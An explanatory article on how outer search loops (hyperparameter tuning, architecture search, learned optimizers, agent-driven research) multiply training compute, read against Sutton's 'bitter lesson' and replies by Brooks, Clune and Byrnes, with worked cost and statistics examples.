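# The compute cost of nested optimization loops and the bitter lesson

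## What are nested optimization loops and the bitter lesson?

A nested optimization loop is a search for better ways to train AI systems in which every step needs at least one training run. Training is itself an optimization, since it adjusts a model to reduce its errors, so the search has one optimization inside another. The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's argument, in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

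Both subjects concern how a laboratory uses a fixed amount of computing power. The laboratory can put all of it into one large run of a method that people designed, or use some of it to look for a better method first. Sutton's essay can be read as supporting either choice.

### Training and its cost

A neural network is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest rule for the shift is

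new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this for thousands or millions of batches. With η too small, training crawls; with η too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can blow up. The rule contains nothing that finds a good η. Somebody has to choose it beforehand.

Researchers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, an essay from the non-profit software group OpenMined, estimates that current models take around 10^26 FLOP. Papers also report compute in GPU-hours (one graphics processor, the usual chip for AI training, running for an hour) or TPU-months (one of Google's own AI chips running for a month, about 730 hours).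 Converting between the units requires knowing the chip. Nvidia's H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second on a well-tuned job, or about 1.4 × 10^18 per hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million GPU-hours. An older chip would need several times as many, so GPU-hours are a poor way to compare papers from different years.

### Runs inside a search

Suppose a researcher wants a good learning rate for a small image classifier that takes one GPU-hour to train. She trains five copies, with learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and scores each on images she held back from training. The copy trained at 0.001 does best. She trains five more at rates between 0.0003 and 0.003, and keeps the best learning rate of the ten.

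Each of these ten trainings is an inner run, a training run done so that someone can judge a design or a training rule. The outer loop is the procedure that proposes learning rates and uses their scores to propose new ones. The search uses ten GPU-hours, whereas guessing a learning rate and training once would have used one. Outer loops generally multiply compute in this way. She discards nine of the ten models and now has a learning rate for her target run, the full-size training run she wanted it for. She could instead have used her habitual learning rate of 0.001 and spent the ten GPU-hours training a single model for ten times as long. Whether that model would have been better depends on how well 0.001 suited it.

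This example is a case of hyperparameter tuning, which searches over settings that training itself does not change, such as the learning rate or the batch size. Architecture search varies the structure of the network, including which layers it has and how they connect. A learned optimizer replaces the update formula above with a small neural network that computes the weight changes. Researchers meta-train this network by using it in many inner runs and adjusting it based on their results. In the newest kind of outer loop, a language-model agent reads the logs of earlier runs, edits the training code and starts the next run.

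An agent of this last kind can change parts of a program that a tuner of settings would leave alone. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes one working on MetaMaze, a maze task in which the player sees only part of the maze. The starting program scored 15.73. The agent found from the logs that the program flattened each two-dimensional view into a string of numbers, which destroyed the geometry of walls and goals. It added a convolutional network, which preserves the layout of an image, and the score rose to 23.03. A richer view centred on the player raised the score to 48.57, and a network with memory raised it to 53.0, above the best human result. A rival search system, MLEvolve, adjusted only numerical settings of the training algorithm and averaged 45.35. The gap between the two systems is uncertain because it compares an average with a single search, but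 tuning alone seems to have matched most of the agent's improvement over the starting program.

AI companies now run loops like this on their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a developer that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems but has not yet reached full autonomy.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's essay claims that AI research has repeatedly followed the same pattern. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation. Sutton writes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

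He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, but the winning programs also learned, by playing against themselves, to estimate how good a position was. In speech recognition, statistical models that did far more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, or used SIFT, a hand-written method for describing distinctive points in a picture. Deep networks replaced these methods and have only convolution and a few invariances built in.

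Sutton's explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper over time, but researchers work as if the supply were constant because their projects are short. With a constant supply, adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve performance. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after ten years, and a method's success then depends on whether it can use the extra computation. A system of hand-written rules gains little from a faster computer, whereas search can examine more possibilities and learning can fit more data with more weights. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

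The chess example supports the essay's argument less clearly than the essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an interested outsider, points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined about 200 million positions per second and evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One of these, a rule for valuing a rook behind a pawn that might capture, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the self-taught approach of DeepMind's later AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He also objects more broadly to the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred and so gives no guidance to someone choosing a method for their current budget.

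In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether the bitter lesson would still hold once human-level AI arrives. Sutton called it an empirical observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next seventy years.

### Two readings

The most common reading of the bitter lesson is that a laboratory should take a simple method and scale up the training run. Patel told Sutton that people had used the essay to justify scaling up large language models, the one way they knew to use enormous amounts of compute to learn about the world. The essay supports this reading, since it says that approaches based on human knowledge complicate methods, make them harder to scale, and take time away from approaches that rely on computation. An outer loop that searches for a slightly better architecture can therefore look like another short-term improvement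 that the next, larger run will make irrelevant.

Sutton does not fully endorse that use of his essay. In Sequoia Capital's podcast conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models are both a positive and a negative example, because they opened the way to enormous scaling but absorb human knowledge from the internet, which is finite. He also rejects the idea that the lesson is an argument against sophisticated algorithms. "You need fancy algorithms," he says, provided that they scale with computation. That leaves room for a search for better algorithms, though it doesn't settle who or what should do it.

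On the other reading, the computer should design the learning algorithm. A learning algorithm that a person designed is also a piece of human knowledge, as are the layout of the network and the formula for updating its weights. If built-in knowledge works less well than search and learning everywhere else, it should work less well here too. "The Bitter Lesson" suggests this reading in its closing passage, which argues that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity of the world, and that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us".

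In context, "them" refers only to good approximations of the outside world, of things like space, objects and other agents. Sutton says people *should* build in the meta-methods, so he isn't calling for a search over learning algorithms there. His later work moves partway toward one. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* reports his view that meta-learning, or learning how to learn, has to be a fundamental building block of general AI. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk, describes his proposed design for an agent, in which every weight has its own learning rate that the agent adjusts while it learns. Unlike the researcher who trains ten classifiers and discards nine, Sutton's agent would tune its learning rates within a single run. He still expects people to be able to write down the core. In a lecture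 at MIT, he imagined an architecture of about five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, gave the full version of the second reading in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), two months after Sutton's essay. The paper proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn as much as possible of what it takes to produce general AI. Clune's main argument extends a trend in computer vision, where people first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote the features by hand and let a program learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 let the program learn everything, with better results. He expects the parts of machine learning that people still design by hand to be learned too, and cites Sutton in support. As early evidence he points to image classifiers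 from architecture search that had taken the top results on two heavily contested benchmarks, CIFAR and ImageNet, though later work complicates that record.

His programme has three pillars: searching for architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithms, and automatically generating the environments in which agents learn. An outer loop drives each one. In the alternative, which he calls the manual path, people must discover dozens or hundreds of building blocks and then combine them, although a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others. Google DeepMind has since taken up the second pillar. A 2025 paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues describes learning the learning algorithms themselves as the "next natural step" after learned components replaced handcrafted ones.

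Clune writes that meta-learning takes a lot of compute because it needs training over many tasks and often requires computing gradients through an entire learning process. This limits both the difficulty of the tasks and the number of outer-loop steps. Like Sutton, he argues that available compute will catch up, noting that training deep networks was also computationally demanding in 2010. He expects the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term. He thinks the automated path is more likely to reach general AI first, but with high uncertainty.

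He also appeals to evolution, a simple outer loop that did produce general intelligence. Evolution shows that such a loop can work, but it is little evidence that anyone has enough compute to run one. OpenMined, arguing against Sutton's preference for learning from scratch, suggests that evolution may have used more than 10^50 operations, counting the neural activity of every organism involved. That is 24 orders of magnitude more than the 10^26 for a current model. The estimate is very rough, but even if it is a trillion times too high, a rerun would take a trillion times the compute of a current model, which nobody could pay for. Clune in effect concedes this when he calls it an open scientific question how to abstract what made evolution succeed into something that fits the compute of the coming years.

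Since early 2026 Clune has pursued the idea at Recursive Superintelligence, an investor-backed start-up. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) describes the company as a bet that AI systems will improve themselves by analysing their own performance. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for Der Spiegel, Martin Schlak (2026) reports that Clune puts the odds of self-improving AI at about ten percent within two years and fifty percent within five.

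Language-model agents make the readings harder to separate. Patel observed that once AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers will grow with compute, so patient, handcrafted design might become a good use of compute. Sutton doubted that this made sense, because the systems would already need the intelligence that the research was meant to reach. But the agent that repaired the MetaMaze program already sits somewhere in between, since it searches by trial and error and also draws on what people have written about convolution and memory.

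### Brooks's reply and a fair comparison

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*. He thinks the celebrated successes still rely on human ingenuity, which has moved to parts of the work that Sutton doesn't count. Convolutional networks label images well because people designed their front end to handle the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks says that making a network learn this too would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. For most problems, people also still had to design the specific network and training regime, and assembling a huge labelled data set is another way of putting in human knowledge.

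Brooks also argued that Moore's law was slowing, so computation would not keep getting cheaper as Sutton expected. This argument has held up less well. Nielsen agreed about the slowdown but thought computation per unit of cost might still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, partly through specialised chips.

The point about hidden design work is harder to dismiss, and it both supports and weakens the case for outer loops. If people were still designing networks and training regimes by hand in 2019, they were doing the work that Clune wants an outer loop to take over. But people have to design the outer loop too. Someone decides which architectures the search may consider, which tasks the inner runs use and what counts as a good score. Clune grants that researchers may have to supply the basic materials of the networks and the settings of the outer loop. In June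 2026 Zitong Yang, who had just completed a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decided which part of the code an AI should improve.

Brooks's remedy is to consider the "total cost of any solution", which for nested loops means comparing the results of each approach at equal total compute, including the search. Suppose each approach has a compute budget C. One uses all of it for a single run of the best hand-designed method. The other uses an amount S to search for a design and the remaining C − S for a target run with that design. The search is worthwhile if this smaller run still produces the better model. Comparing only the two final runs would treat S as zero. For a language-model agent, S must include the compute for both the agent and its inner runs. When many target runs reuse one design, the search compute is spread across them. A search that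 isn't worthwhile at one budget may also become worthwhile at a larger one, which is another form of Nielsen's objection to "ultimately".

This accounting favors hand-designed methods because it leaves out the compute used to develop them. Researchers arrived at these methods by training models, looking at the results and trying again, which is an outer loop run by people instead of a search program. Clune speaks of "armies of human scientists" who had already optimized the standard image benchmarks. Nobody has a full tally of the compute they used, and a laboratory choosing a method today does not have to repeat that work.

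## Why does an outer loop multiply the cost of training?

Calculating the loss for one setting of a small network's weights takes a fraction of a second. Judging an architecture or a learning rate takes a whole inner run. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, write the problem as

minimize over a: L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) = the weights w that minimize L_train(w, a)

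Here, a is an architecture, L_train is the loss on the training examples, and L_val is the loss on examples outside the training set. The part after "where" is the inner training run, which must be repeated for every new a.

### The cost formula

Suppose the outer loop takes K steps. At each step it proposes N candidates and trains each one s times, from different random seeds, so that luck averages out. One inner run costs c, and working out the next proposals costs p per step. The search then costs

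C = K × (N × s × c + p)

The learning-rate search described earlier had K = 2, N = 5, s = 1 and c = 1 GPU-hour, with p close to zero because the researcher only had to look at the scores. The search therefore took ten GPU-hours. With three seeds per candidate, it would have taken thirty.

The proposer's cost p matters when the proposer is a large language model and the tests are quick. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a program with blanks for the numbers, and a conventional numerical optimizer fills them by trying about 100 settings. One proposal takes minutes and one test takes seconds, so all 100 tests add only 10 to 100 percent to p. Gallego notes that the comparison reverses when each test is a full training run. At one GPU-hour per run, the tests would take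 100 GPU-hours per proposal, and the language model's few minutes would be negligible.

The same system has an extra level of nesting. The language model searches over program structures, and the optimizer searches over numbers within each structure. If every test were a training run, each structure would cost 100 runs instead of one, and trying 50 structures would cost 5,000. In general the numbers of trials at the different levels multiply:

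total inner runs = M₁ × M₂ × … × M_L

Three levels with 100 trials each require a million runs. Leaving out the tuning level avoids most of those runs, but the search may then reject good designs. Gallego tested the system on Cleanup, a simulated game in which agents choose between gathering apples and cleaning a shared river. One proposed program scored −0.10 with the numbers the language model guessed, the worst in its group, but 0.582 after tuning, the best in the group. A search without the tuning level discarded that program and peaked at 0.480.

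Research on search methods adds another level. To learn whether one method finds better designs than another, researchers have to run both searches in full, and repeat them if the results vary.

### Two early searches

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), from Google Brain, made the field well known. It used a small recurrent network, the controller, to generate each architecture as a sequence of choices: the height, width and number of filters in each layer, and which earlier layers fed into it. The system then trained that architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and used its accuracy to adjust the controller. The controller had only two layers of 35 units, so p was negligible. Each controller update used eight architectures (N = 8) with one seed each (s = 1), and the search trained 12,800 architectures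 in all, so K was 1,600.

A year later, in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched for a small block of layers, or cell, that they could stack to make networks of any size. The resulting networks are known as NASNet. The search trained 20,000 networks and updated its controller after every 20, so K was 1,000 and N was 20. They then trained the best 250 to convergence to pick a winner.

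| | 2016 search | NASNet search |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 12,800 | 20,000 |
| Passes through the data per network | 50 | 20 |
| GPUs | 800 | 450 or 500 |
| Duration | 28 days (disputed) | 4 days |
| GPU-days | 22,400 | about 2,000 |
| GPU-hours per network | 42 | about 2.4 |

The duration of the 2016 search is uncertain. Zoph and Le report training 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs but give no total time. A survey by White and colleagues gives two weeks, and the NASNet paper gives 28 days. The longer figure is probably right, since Zoph and Le also co-wrote the NASNet paper. That paper multiplies 800 GPUs by 28 days and labels the result 22,400 GPU-hours. The unit should be GPU-days, so copying the label understates the compute by a factor of 24. The correct figure is about 540,000 GPU-hours, or half that if the search took two weeks. For NASNet's own search, the main text gives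 500 GPUs and the appendix 450, which makes little difference.

Each NASNet inner run took far less computing time because the networks were small, trained for fewer passes and ran on newer chips. Zoph and colleagues credit the new procedure with cutting that time roughly sevenfold, after allowing for the faster hardware.

Neither search was large by present standards. The Nvidia K40 chips of 2016 could perform at most about 4.3 × 10^12 operations per second, so 22,400 GPU-days comes to less than 10^22 FLOP, under a ten-thousandth of a current training run of 10^26 FLOP. The searches were feasible because each inner run was tiny. A laboratory that trained 12,800 candidates at 10^26 FLOP each would need about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP.

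### What an inner run can supply

The number of inner runs a search needs depends partly on how much guidance each run provides. The three common ways to get that guidance differ in how much compute they use and in what they can search over.

The simplest is to score the finished run. Zoph and Le took the best accuracy from the last five passes through the data, cubed it, and used the result as a reward R. Their controller then moved in the direction

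average over the m networks in a batch of: (R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(choice)

where P(choice) is the probability the controller gave to each choice it made, and b is a running average of earlier accuracies. Every choice in an above-average network becomes more likely, and every choice in a below-average one less likely. That includes bad choices that happened to sit in a good network. One number cannot separate them, and only averaging over many networks does. Zoph and Le describe the estimate as unbiased but with very high variance, which is why they subtract b. The advantage of scoring is that it works on anything. An architecture can have three layers or four but not 3.01, so there is no slope to follow, and scoring doesn't need one.

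When the design consists of continuous numbers, such as learning rates or the weights of a learned optimizer, a program can differentiate through the whole run. Each training step is a formula that turns old weights into new ones, so the run is one long formula. The chain rule then gives the slope of the final loss with respect to every number in the design at once, using a few times the calculation of a single run. But this calculation works backwards from the last step to the first and needs the intermediate weights. For a model with 10 million weights, at four bytes each, one copy takes 40 megabytes. Storing a copy for each of 10,000 steps takes 400 gigabytes, several times the memory of one H100 chip, before counting the other intermediate results. Recomputing some steps instead of storing them saves memory but requires more calculation.

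Long runs also make the slope unreliable. A small change that grows by one percent at each step is about 10^43 times larger after 10,000 steps, while one that shrinks by one percent at each step ends up too small to measure.

Evolution strategies avoid both problems by using paired runs. The outer loop takes its current design φ, a list of numbers, picks a random direction ε and a small step h, and trains one model with φ + hε and another with φ − hε. The difference between their final losses gives the slope in that direction:

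slope along ε ≈ [L(φ + hε) − L(φ − hε)] / 2h

The method then repeats this for many directions and averages the results. Neither run needs more memory than ordinary training, all the pairs can run at the same time, and giving both members of a pair the same random seed cancels some of the noise. But each pair requires two inner runs and measures only one direction. For a learned optimizer with 1,000 weights, a full set of slopes takes about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 runs, while differentiating through the run takes only one. A rough direction from far fewer pairs is often good enough to make progress.

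### Noise and seeds

Two training runs of the same design give different results because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. The best NASNet design averaged a 2.40% error rate over five runs, while its best single run reached 2.19%. This gap of 0.21 percentage points is larger than the 0.16 points by which the average beat the previous record. The best of five normally distributed results is typically about 1.16 standard deviations from the mean. If the 2.19% run was one of the five, the standard deviation was roughly 0.18 points, or about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale.

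Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a candidate really beats a baseline. The number of runs she needs of each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the size of the true gain. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. With σ = 0.002, a gain of 0.005 takes about 3 seeds per candidate and a gain of 0.002 takes 16. If she has to estimate σ from the same few runs, as she usually does, the numbers rise to 4 and 17.

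The number of seeds required grows with the square of σ/δ, so halving the gain δ quadruples it. The number is highest in mature fields, where the remaining improvements are small. Training each of NASNet's 20,000 candidates with seventeen seeds would have increased the compute from 2,000 GPU-days to 34,000.

Testing many candidates produces many false winners. At the 5% level, 2.5% of useless changes will look like improvements, which is 500 out of 20,000. To make even one false winner unlikely, the search would need about four times as many seeds per candidate. Picking the top score without any test doesn't solve the problem, because even if all 20,000 designs were equally good, the luckiest would score about four standard deviations, or 0.008, above the average. Zoph and colleagues trained every candidate once and then gave only the top 250 a longer run. That takes much less compute than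 running 17 seeds for every candidate, although a good design can be dropped if its first run is unlucky.

### Serial time

An outer loop also takes calendar time, which the formula doesn't include. Candidates within a step can train in parallel, but the steps must run one after another because each uses the results of the last. A loop with three-month inner runs can complete only four steps a year, however many chips the laboratory owns, while one with five-minute runs can complete about 105,000.

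On a single GPU, the 2016 search would have taken 61 years. It used 800 GPUs, each of which trained about 16 networks one after another. Running them in parallel meant that the controller had to propose its first 800 networks before it had seen any results, and it made later proposals while hundreds of runs were unfinished. If each run took three months, 16 rounds would take four years. A laboratory could test more candidates in each round, but it would have very few chances to act on the results.

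### Can an outer loop design a complex algorithm?

This slowness is central to AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Clune calls general AI. Evolution designed the brain's learning algorithm without any understanding of it. Byrnes asks whether an automated search could likewise do most of the design work for an AGI, but he expects people to do it instead.

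Byrnes reasons that an algorithm of this kind has to build a common-sense picture of the world from nothing before anyone can judge how good it is. Humans need years to do that, and he guesses that early versions on a computer would need at least weeks or months per inner run. An outer loop could then complete so few runs in a realistic project that it would gather only "dozens of bits" of information. He thinks that is enough to tune settings in an algorithm that people designed, but too little to produce one that they would never have thought of. He also expects that programmers would examine each run, form hypotheses and try small tests rather than wait for the outer loop.

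A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking the best of 20,000 candidates takes about 14 bits, since 2^14 is roughly 16,000. White and colleagues count 10^35 possible designs in NASNet's search space, and picking one of them takes 116 bits. They also point out that the best of k random picks lies, on average, in the top 100/k percent of designs. On average, then, 100 training runs reach the top 1% and 1,000 reach the top 0.1%, and each further bit doubles the number of training runs needed.

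However, fourteen bits is too low for a search that learns from earlier runs. If scores vary over a range of 0.05 and the noise is 0.002, one run can distinguish about 25 levels, which is up to 4.6 bits. In principle, 20,000 runs could then supply around 90,000 bits, though real searches extract far less. Byrnes's conclusion depends more on the length of the inner run than on how the bits are counted, because four sequential runs a year would supply fewer than 20 bits even at 4.6 bits each.

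Byrnes argues more generally that automated design works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write by hand. An image classifier is one example, because it has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms are a poorer fit because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and their principles are simple enough for people to write down.

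In the first and sharpest comment under the post, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called it "pretty strawmanish" and complained that it ignored the bitter lesson, Clune's AI-generating algorithms and existing research on evolving optimizers and learning rules. One of his examples was a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which, as he read it, evolutionary search invented temporal-difference learning. Sutton introduced that method in the 1980s. A program that uses it improves its predictions of future reward by comparing them with its own later predictions.

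Byrnes replied that the search had only found a loss function, which he calculated to contain at most 104 bits. Running the resulting algorithm would also take human-written code, which he guessed would be many thousands of lines long. The researchers had deliberately chosen a search language that could express existing algorithms, so temporal-difference learning was already among the algorithms it could find. Byrnes seems to be right about this example. But 104 bits is the length of the answer, and a search needs fewer bits if many of the possible answers are good. People can make good answers more common by designing the search space well, but then they are again supplying part of the design. Byrnes's reply did not address AutoML-Zero, which Gwern had also named. That search builds learning programs out of basic mathematical operations, so it begins with much less human design.

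They also disagreed about Sutton's bitter lesson. Byrnes reads it as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess. He doesn't think it warns against people writing learning algorithms, and he points out that people wrote every one that Sutton praises. He cites the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as a case where people moved the field forward by inventing a better learning algorithm.

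Other commenters objected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. This ability is a kind of learning algorithm, and ordinary training produced it without anyone writing it. Ordinary training gets a slope for every weight from every batch and doesn't start again each time, so it avoids the shortage of bits. Byrnes granted part of this but doubted that a model could keep building new knowledge on top of old without changing its weights. Later language models have taken the ability well beyond what GPT-3 could do, which strengthens the objection but doesn't support using an outer loop that restarts training at every step.

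One commenter agreed that progress in meta-learning had been weak, but thought the approach could still work with more compute, perhaps 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes outer loops as sample-inefficient, but values them because they act on ground truth, such as death or bankruptcy. A slow outer loop can correct a fast inner learner that is pursuing the wrong thing, and this takes far fewer bits of information than designing the learner would.

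### Biological evolution as the extreme case

Evolution is an outer loop in which each inner run is an animal's lifetime and the score is its number of surviving offspring. Ajeya Cotra estimated the total computation of evolution in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She used it as one of several guesses at the computing power needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and compared these guesses with the computing power that laboratories could afford.

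Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the arithmetic. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode, a small worm, and that about 10^21 individuals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. Over roughly a billion years, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds, that comes to

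10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's estimate for a single lifetime is far smaller. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, an estimate based on a human brain's development from birth to age 32 came to about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra raised the median to about 10^28, partly because artificial systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The 10^27 figure already seems to include a large allowance for this, since 32 years at 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the brain, comes to only about 10^24. Depending on which lifetime figure one uses, evolution used between 10^13 and 10^17 times as much compute as one run of the inner loop.

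The total is very uncertain, but the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun provides a rough physical check. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review, Ahuja and Schmidt convert this energy to computation at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. They get upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Using the theoretical minimum energy per operation instead would raise the limit by four to six orders of magnitude. OpenMined's guess of more than 10^50 exceeds even this higher limit, so it looks much too high. But 10^40 FLOP is 10^14 times the compute of a current training run.

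Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for rerunning evolution may not be the ceiling on the compute needed for general intelligence that some readers have taken it to be. Sempere objects that it counts only what happened inside nervous systems. A rerun would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could take much more compute. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much more but made little headway. One reply is that simple games might be a rich enough environment, but nobody has shown that they are.

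Most other objections point towards a lower cost. Evolution had no gradients to follow, and its only feedback was which animals had offspring. Cotra's "genome anchor" keeps a structure like evolution's, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but assumes a gradient-based search. Epoch AI gives the anchor's median as 10^33 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution figure. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, as Byrnes points out, while the cortex has over 100 trillion synapses, so nearly everything an adult knows must come from the inner run. Byrnes also argues that engineers have never needed to repeat evolution's search. The Wright brothers, for example, borrowed ideas from soaring birds and worked out the rest themselves.

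Cotra gave the evolution figure only a 10% weight, and it had little influence on her forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Her date of about 2050 now looks much too late, mainly because she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about threefold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had rejected the method because he expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant. The retrospective finds no such shift so far, but the speed of algorithmic progress supports his general point that people would not need as much compute as nature used.

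Evolution spread its computation over an enormous number of small, short-lived learners. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the best known way for a developer to get capabilities from a fixed budget is to train one big model, and that splitting the budget across millions of tiny ones would be a poor use of it. His approach still includes a small outer loop. He notes that OpenAI used small models to tune the training process before the single large run that produced GPT-4.

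## How can the inner training runs be made cheaper?

Searches rarely train their candidates at full size. Instead, they use proxy runs, which are inner runs that are smaller or shorter than the runs they stand for. In the compute formula C = K × (N × s × c + p), a proxy run lowers c, the compute used by one inner run.

A dispute over carbon emissions shows how much compute small proxy models can save. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell et al., 2019) estimated that the search behind the Evolved Transformer, a Google language model, had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021), written mostly by Google researchers, put the figure at about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The first paper had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but it had used small proxies, and this mistake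 inflated the estimate about 19 times. Google's efficient chips and data centres explain the remaining factor of nearly five.

Proxy runs are useful only if they rank candidates in roughly the same order as full runs would. Each way of cutting c can make that ranking inaccurate for a different reason.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst and trains the survivors for longer. Despite the name, it need not keep half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, recommend keeping a third or a quarter. With 81 candidates and a third kept each time, the schedule is:

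| Round | Candidates | Passes through the data, each | Passes in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | | | 405 |

Training all 81 candidates for 81 passes each would take 6,561 passes, about 16 times the total of 405. That total assumes that every round starts training from scratch. If the survivors continue from their saved weights, it falls to 297. The winner still needs all 81 passes, so a laboratory with enough chips to train every candidate at once would save compute but no calendar time.

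The schedule drops 54 of its 81 candidates after a single pass, and some of them may have done well with more training. A candidate with a low learning rate, for example, can have a high loss at first and still finish well. Li and colleagues describe each candidate's loss as lying within a band around its final value, and the band narrows as training proceeds. A search can safely separate two candidates once each loss is within half the gap between the two final losses from its own final value. Candidates with similar final losses therefore need longer runs, but nobody knows the gap or the width of the bands beforehand.

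Hyperband deals with this by running several schedules, five in the example above, that differ in how early they drop candidates. The one in the table drops them earliest, while the one at the other extreme trains five candidates for the full 81 passes each. Together, the five schedules try 128 candidates in 1,701 passes, the equivalent of 21 full runs.

When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits, the best single schedule was the second boldest, which starts 27 candidates at three passes each. Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to pick that schedule in advance. On three larger image tasks, it found good settings over 20 times faster than random search, which trains randomly chosen settings in full. But the boldest schedule alone clearly beat Hyperband on two of these tasks, so Hyperband's caution hurt its results there. On the third, Hyperband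 did worse than a method that also stopped runs early and used a statistical model of past scores to choose new settings.

### Sharing weights between candidates

Early architecture searches threw away each network's weights after recording its accuracy. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan et al., 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights. ENAS builds one large network that contains every candidate as a part. Later papers call this network a supernet. Each possible operation, such as a 3×3 filter in the fourth layer, has a single set of weights, shared by every candidate that includes it.

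The search alternates between two phases. In the first, it makes one pass through the training images. The controller picks a candidate for each batch, and training adjusts only the weights in that candidate. In the second, the weights stay fixed while the controller spends about 2,000 steps proposing candidates and learning from their accuracy on small batches of validation images. Judging a candidate takes one calculation on one batch, instead of the 2.4 GPU-hours an inner run took in the NASNet search. At the end, the search samples several candidates, scores each on a single batch and retrains only the best one from scratch.

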